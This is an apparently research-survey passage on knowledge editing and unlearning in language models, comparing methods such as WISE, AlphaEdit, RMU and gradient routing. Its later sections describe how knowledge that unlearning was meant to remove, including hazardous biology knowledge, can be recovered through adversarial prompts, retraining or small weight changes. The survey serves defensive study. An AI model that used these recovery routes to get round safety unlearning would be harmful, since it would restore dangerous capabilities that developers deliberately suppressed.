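Ningyu Zhang's group at Zhejiang treats such failures as design problems. It argues for editing because models need regular corrections, retraining is expensive, and better tools can make the corrections more reliable. In *WISE* (2024), Peng Wang, Zexi Li, Ningyu Zhang and colleagues argue that where an edit is stored matters most. Changing the model's parameters causes conflicts with old knowledge and earlier edits, while retrieving stored edits at run time generalizes badly. They call the difficulty of achieving reliability,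 generalization and locality together an "impossible triangle".

WISE leaves the original feed-forward matrix unchanged and writes edits into a copy, called the side memory. A router sends a question to the copy if it seems to concern an edited fact and to the original if not. Within the copy, WISE writes different batches of edits into different subsets of the parameters and later merges the subsets. As long as the router is right, edits don't interfere with unrelated questions, because those questions still go through the original matrix.

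WISE's design is attractive for correcting facts, but it cannot erase them. It only suppresses the old fact, which remains in the original matrix, and anyone with a copy of the weights can bypass the router.

The group's toolkits have the same practical aim. EasyEdit puts many editing methods behind one interface so developers can compare them on the same measures. EasyEdit2 (2025) alters a model's activations as the model runs, which can change its tone, safety behaviour or factual answers without changing its parameters.

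The Zhejiang group has also documented harm from editing. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhoubo Li, Ningyu Zhang and colleagues found that logically conflicting edits can leave contradictory facts in a model. They also edited facts to make them false and then edited them back. The model gave the original answer again, but it had become worse at giving the other correct answers to questions that have several. Editing all the correct answers together partly fixed this.

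The interference formula would not predict this damage. If the second edit restored the original value exactly, $\delta_2$ would equal $-\delta_1$ and the two effects would cancel for every other fact. But editing methods search for any value that produces the right answer, which may differ from the original. Some of the harm therefore comes from the choice of value and would remain even if no two keys overlapped.

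### Thousands of edits

By 2026, several methods could make far more edits than ROME or MEMIT could. Bingqing Liu and colleagues started from the observation that making 10,000 edits jointly works much better than making them one after another. Their method reproduces the joint solution at every step by keeping two running sums:

$$W_n=W_0+B_nA_n^{-1},\quad A_n=\lambda_1\sum_i k_ik_i^\top+\lambda_2K_0K_0^\top,\quad B_n=\lambda_1\sum_i (v_i-W_0k_i)k_i^\top$$

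The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between new and old facts. The method now measures each change against the original matrix $W_0$ instead of $W_{i-1}$, which removes the feedback between edits. In the worst case, the model's weights grow linearly under methods that ignore earlier edits and logarithmically under those that protect them, such as AlphaEdit. Under the method that uses $W_0$, this growth is bounded by a constant, provided that the keys and values stay fixed and each layer has an independent objective.

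That result weakens Hu and colleagues' claim to have found the fundamental reason for failure. The keys overlap equally whether edits are made together or in sequence, yet only sequential editing wrecks the model. Superposition explains why edits interfere, but much of the collapse comes from how earlier methods add them up.

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) address a different source of accumulation. Each edit has a gradient, the direction in which the layer's output should move. Part of that direction is common to all edits, so repeating it would push the model the same way every time. Their method, StableEdit, keeps a running average of the gradients, subtracts it, and rescales the rest before computing the update. This keeps successive updates nearly perpendicular to each other. With methods that normalize gradients this way, edits worked better when other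 edits had preceded them, because the earlier edits improve the running average.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. It lists the numbers of both updates and edits, because an update can contain one edit or a batch of 100.

| Method, model and dataset | Edits | Updates | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingqing Liu's method, Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 10,000 | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |
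| Bingqing Liu's method, Qwen3-8B, ZsRE | 10,000 | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 20,000 | 200 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 20,000 | 200 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| StableEdit, Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 20,000 | 200 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 |
| StableEdit, Llama 3 8B, WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 5,000 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 53.8 |

Batching helps explain why AlphaEdit survives 20,000 edits in one row of the table, although Bingqing Liu and colleagues found that it failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. Its results also vary widely between datasets, and Ma and colleagues recorded scores of zero for it on all four datasets they tried with Mistral 7B.

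The scores for unrelated questions are the hardest to interpret. On CounterFact, Bingqing Liu's method scored only 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the low score at 10,000 reflects a poor start more than a gradual decline. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5% over the same period. On WikiBigEdit, StableEdit raised the score for unrelated questions from 38.9% in the unedited model to 53.8%. This score seems to measure whether answers are correct, because a measure of whether they had stayed the same could not rise above its value for the unedited model. Gains from learning the style of the questions could therefore hide damage to particular facts.

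Side memories now hold more edits too. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) stores edits in a separate list of keys and values attached to one layer and, like WISE, leaves the original parameters unchanged. Fang, Xie and Ran report an overall score above 0.93 after 50,000 edits on ZsRE.

A method that can make many edits may still fail in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods on realistic question answering and found a success rate of 38.5%, against the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The largest cause of the gap was teacher forcing, a testing practice that feeds the model the correct answer so far as it predicts each next token. If the model gets the first word wrong, the test supplies the right one before the next prediction, and it also reveals how long the answer should be. Without this help, existing methods failed badly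 after only 1,000 edits in sequence. Ma and colleagues use the measures of earlier papers, so their results for 500,000 edits may be weaker under Yang's test.

Harder tests can reveal problems after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measures whether edited models can still use new facts when following instructions. Its method, RoSE, beat AlphaEdit and WISE over short sequences of edits, but on Llama 3.1 8B its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. The 2026 methods are a real advance for updating very large numbers of simple facts, but the evidence supports far fewer edits when the model has to use the facts in varied ways.

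### The CASIA group's remedies

Hu and colleagues suggested editing larger models, or breaking knowledge into cleaner components and editing those. Chen and colleagues tried the second approach in *The Knowledge Microscope*, using sparse-autoencoder features, each of which ideally responds to one thing. In Gemma 2, switching off the most active feature for a fact cut the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of switching off a neuron.

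They then tested whether features allow cleaner erasure. They invented 1,500 private facts, such as social security numbers, wrote six questions for each, and fine-tuned the model on them. Their method, FeatureEdit, traces each feature back to the activations it affects most and sets selected weights to zero, whereas the neuron method erases whole columns of the matrix.

| Measure | Features | Neurons |
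|---|---|---|
| Failure to answer the original question | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
| Failure to answer rewordings | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| Correct answers to unrelated questions | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

Query localization gives reason to hope for this gain on rewordings, since a feature may capture what several wordings have in common. But the neuron method may have been a weak baseline. In the group's earlier experiment on LLaMA3-8B, erasing the neurons for one wording left locality at 0.90, compared with 0.2 here. The private facts had also been added recently through fine-tuning, and might be easier to remove than facts that appeared many times in a model's original training. Even after the erasure, the model answered about a fifth of the original questions and three-tenths of the rewordings, which would be a serious leak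 of social security numbers.

A deeper difficulty is that an edit has to change the model's own weights, where facts still overlap even when the autoencoder's features separate them. Chen and colleagues call their way of mapping features back to weights suboptimal and expect the mapping to need new algorithms.

The group's more recent work moves from editing facts to teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones. *Harmonizing the Past, Present, and Future* (2026), by Jinhui Chen and colleagues, including Liu, proposes PaRSP, which is summarised on the ACL Anthology's page *Kang Liu*. PaRSP distinguishes specialized neurons from generalist ones, finds a small core of neurons for each task, and trains only that core. Like AlphaEdit, it uses a null-space constraint to keep updates from interfering with what the model already knows. Most of the network stays fixed, which also leaves capacity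 for later tasks. SpaRTA, another 2026 method from the group, keeps shared and task-specific knowledge in orthogonal subspaces.

Both methods reduce interference by restricting how new training can change the model, and their reported results are better than those of earlier continual-learning methods. However, they are designed to preserve old knowledge, and erasure requires destroying some of it. A null-space constraint could help a developer protect legitimate biology knowledge during unlearning, but the developer would still need another method to remove the dangerous knowledge.

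## Tests of whether edited and unlearned models still hold the old knowledge

Researchers have to try to recover knowledge to find out whether a method has removed it. The usual measures of editing don't include this step, and a model that still holds the old answer can score well on all of them.

### Edits that give way

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if it passes the usual tests but the model returns to the old answer when certain text precedes the question. For example, a model whose answer for the capital of Tanzania has been corrected from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma might complete "The capital of Tanzania is" with "Dodoma", but return to "Dar es Salaam" if a short encyclopedia entry on Dar es Salaam comes first.

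The CASIA researchers tested seven editing methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models. On the Llama model, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one for 100% of the edited questions and 84% of rewordings. But when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the question, the model gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, this rate rose from 53.6% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.6% on the 14-billion-parameter one.

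These failure rates come from a selected set of cases. The researchers edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. They do not report how many cases they discarded, so the rates cannot be used to work out how often an ordinary edit is superficial. The comparison between methods is more informative, because AlphaEdit did worse than both ROME and MEMIT with Wikipedia text on the Llama model, even though the test set was selected for failures of those two methods.

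Because the added text also mentions the old answer, a model could produce "Dar es Salaam" by copying it from the prompt, as context heads do, without recalling it. Putting a summary of a third city first would help separate copying from recall, but the paper reports no such control.

Xie and colleagues trace the old answer's return to two parts of the network. In early layers, the added text weakens the build-up of the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer doesn't build up there. In later layers, certain attention heads write the old answer into the position from which the model predicts the next word. Silencing these heads after a ROME edit cut the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. Much of the old answer's support therefore came from elsewhere. The researchers picked these heads because their output pointed to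 the old answer, and they report no comparison with randomly chosen heads.

Their experiment on unlearned models is harder to explain by copying. They used gradient ascent to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget famous people, then kept 50 questions that the model normally refused but answered correctly when they added adversarial text. Late attention heads still carried the old answers. Each head's output is a sum of fixed directions, and removing the 10% of these directions that contributed most to the answer cut its probability from 54% to 29%. Because the questions were selected this way, the result can't show how common the problem is, but in these cases the model was suppressing answers it still held.

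### Forgetting famous people

The famous people came from RWKU, the CASIA group's unlearning benchmark. It has 200 targets, such as Stephen King, and supplies no training text about them, so the forget set is text the model generates about the target. The probes include fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions and nine kinds of handwritten adversarial question. RWKU also tests neighbouring knowledge. A model that has forgotten J.K. Rowling should no longer name the author of *Harry Potter*, but it should still be able to name Harry's best friends.

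In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used RWKU to compare standard methods with their own more robust versions. One standard method, negative preference optimization (NPO), is a more stable variant of gradient ascent that limits how far the model drifts from the original. The table gives average scores for ten targets on Llama 3 8B. A score is roughly the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's answer.

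| Version of the model | Questions about the target | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent, robust version | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO, robust version | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO, robust version with a retain term | 19.5 | 69.4 |

Even without an optimized attack, much of the knowledge could still be recovered after standard unlearning. Gradient ascent removed little of it, and the model kept more than half of its original score after NPO. The NPO model scored higher on fill-in-the-blank questions (46.6) than on direct ones (39.0).

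The researchers then attacked ten models that had undergone NPO. The attacks raised the score by at most 15.25 points. They worked best when the attacker had the test questions, and less well when the attacker knew only the target or didn't know even the target. Attacks developed on the original model worked almost as well as those developed on the unlearned one, so keeping an unlearned model's weights secret gives little protection if the original is public.

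Yuan and colleagues also report in their abstract that they recovered knowledge on 55.2% of questions. Their introduction gives 54%, and they never explain how they counted. The figure may be the score under attack rather than the rise, because an NPO model that starts at about 40, as in the table, and gains 15 points ends up at about 55. If so, the model had never forgotten most of the "recovered" answers. Alternatively, they may have counted every question on which the attack improved the answer at all, which could fit a modest average rise if many of the improvements were small. The 15.25-point rise is the safer figure to use.

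Their defence, latent adversarial unlearning, prepares the model for attacks by disturbing its internal activations during training:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa} L\big(h_\theta(g_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the early part of the network, $h_\theta$ is the rest, and $L$ is the loss on the old answer $y$. The inner step searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the old answer as likely as possible. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters to make the answer unlikely even with that change in place. This takes much less compute than searching for adversarial text, and one change to the activations can substitute for many different prompts.

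The defence lowered NPO's score on the target from 40.3 to 15.5, and attacks on the resulting models gained only about half as much as before. It also lowered the score for neighbouring knowledge from 75.1 to 63.3, a loss of 15.7%, though the abstract gives this loss as less than 11.6%. With robust gradient ascent, the loss was 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used only questions, with no retraining, so they can't show whether the defence removes knowledge or suppresses it more thoroughly.

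### Hazardous knowledge and its recovery

The 2024 paper that introduced the WMDP questions, by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). In the notation of Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, RMU minimises:

$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x^f}\,\big\|z^f_\theta-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x^r}\,\big\|z^r_\theta-z^r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|^2$$

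The vectors $z^f_\theta$ and $z^r_\theta$ are the model's activations at one layer for text to forget and text to retain, respectively. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector $c\,u$, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps the activations for other text near those of the original model, $z^r_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Neither term measures whether the knowledge is still in the parameters.

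On WMDP's own biology test, RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from about 64% to about 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by only about a point. Li and colleagues suggested that unlearning could be a practical way to reduce malicious use. But Dang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' paper, among others, for the finding that unlearned knowledge can return with further training.

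Later tests were much less favourable. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that Jakub Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's biology accuracy to 64.7% without changing any of its weights. Its accuracy before unlearning was 64.4%. The procedure did not teach the model biology, so the model must have held the knowledge all along. Across the methods Łucki's team tested, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the entire effect of unlearning.

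Recovery through retraining is harder to interpret, because the model might be learning the material again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger addressed this by retraining models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Dang and colleagues also cite studies in which knowledge returned after training on unrelated tasks, or after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. People retrain and quantize models for ordinary reasons, so a user could undo unlearning by accident.

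Unlearning can also make a model respond badly to harmless questions. Dang and colleagues found that a single term from the forgotten material can cause this. They compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, because training has tied the term to disrupted activations. For example, a vaccine researcher who mentions a particular virus might get a bad answer to a safe question. Adding random noise to the activations for retained text during unlearning reduced the problem, but this protects the retained knowledge and does not help remove the knowledge the model is meant to forget.

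Shankar and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge requires "true forgetting", where the model behaves as if developers had retrained it without the material, and that none of the methods they review achieves this. That standard is very strict, and a developer might settle for making the knowledge hard to recover. But Łucki's result suggests that RMU-style unlearning doesn't do that either, at least when someone has the weights.

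### Editing methods used for unlearning

Editing methods can be used for unlearning by making a refusal the new answer. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods this way, along with four older unlearning methods. The table gives the results for 40 facts that Llama 2 7B had learned in pretraining. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the original model scored 0.82.

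| Method | Questions to forget | Rewordings | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference (ascent with a retain term) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent got a perfect forgetting score, but only by breaking the model. AlphaEdit had the best balance, and WISE preserved other answers best. ROME and MEMIT also broke the model at first, but they came close to AlphaEdit when the researchers merged several questions into one edit, with one refusal as the answer to all of them.

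The result is less general than it sounds. On Mistral 7B, WISE scored only 0.13 on questions whose answers should have stayed the same. For facts that Llama 2 had learned through recent fine-tuning, AlphaEdit scored 0.25 on other questions, while gradient difference scored 0.80. The comparison leaves out NPO and RMU, and its lead author, Zexi Li, also co-authored WISE.

The main tests check whether the old answer reappears when a question is reworded, but not when the model is retrained. They therefore measure suppression, which is all that WISE can achieve. Experiments by Xie and colleagues give reason to doubt that AlphaEdit does more. Editing methods are strong baselines for making a model decline a question politely, but for hazardous knowledge, a developer would need evidence that the answer is no longer in the model.

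Ningyu Zhang's group at Zhejiang has concentrated on the opposite failure, where unlearning removes too much. Its 2024 benchmark, KnowUnDo, covers copyrighted and private material and separates what a model should forget from related knowledge it should keep. Bozhong Tian, Zhang and colleagues found that existing methods often erased both. Their method, MemFlex, uses gradients to find the parameters that matter most for the sensitive material and updates only those. This improved the balance between forgetting and retention, but it assumes, as locate-then-edit does, that the unwanted knowledge is stored in its own parameters.

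### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter training data so that a model never learns the knowledge they would otherwise try to erase. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. Earlier defences, applied after training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

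Stephen Casper overstated the protection when he said, in a University of Oxford statement, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) expect that an attacker with enough data or computing power could partly restore the missing knowledge even in a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues themselves found that filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against someone who lacks the information and relies on the model to provide it.

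The filter also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It removed more than 8% of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could keep the harmless parts of a mixed document.

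### Gradient routing

Locate-then-edit methods try to find where training has stored a fact. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets the developer choose the location in advance. During training, text labeled hazardous mainly updates a reserved part of the network. The developer later deletes that part and briefly retrains the rest to repair the damage.

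This can work even if some hazardous text has no label. Once the reserved part has learned a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text about that subject. That leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network is trained less strongly to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It partly answers the objection that nobody can list every text behind a model's knowledge, because labelling a sample may be enough for the reserved part to absorb the rest.

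They tested gradient routing on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, using only 20 virology-related tokens as labels. After deletion, repair and retraining on two hazardous examples, loss was 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on general text. The 0.182 increase raises perplexity by about 20%, which is a real difference but far from a complete loss of the knowledge. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, gradient routing removed more of the target knowledge than filtering when labels were incomplete, but did more damage to the rest of the model. With complete labels, filtering was more resistant to retraining.

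Shilov and colleagues improved gradient routing and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model trained on all the data. All the models relearned biology, but an RMU model needed only 13 million tokens, while the gradient-routed model needed 92 million. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was. Gradient routing took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

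Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with GRAM, which has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for approved laboratories and leave it off for everyone else. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave results close to filtering out its data, and the gap between removed and retained subjects grew with model size. GRAM also resisted retraining much better than unlearning after training did, but the test used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than Shilov and colleagues used. Anyone who released the weights would have to delete the module first.

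Removing a subject's data doesn't remove everything a model can work out about it. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen one category still predicted stories in that category as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. With GRAM the figure was 61%. The model had learned most of what it needed from the other stories, and a model might likewise learn part of virology from general biology.

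The largest experiments so far are in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which used gradient routing in reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model and in fine-tuning on a 32-billion-parameter one. Updates went into small added modules while the pretrained model stayed frozen. Deleting a module can therefore remove what later training added, but not any hazardous knowledge from pretraining.
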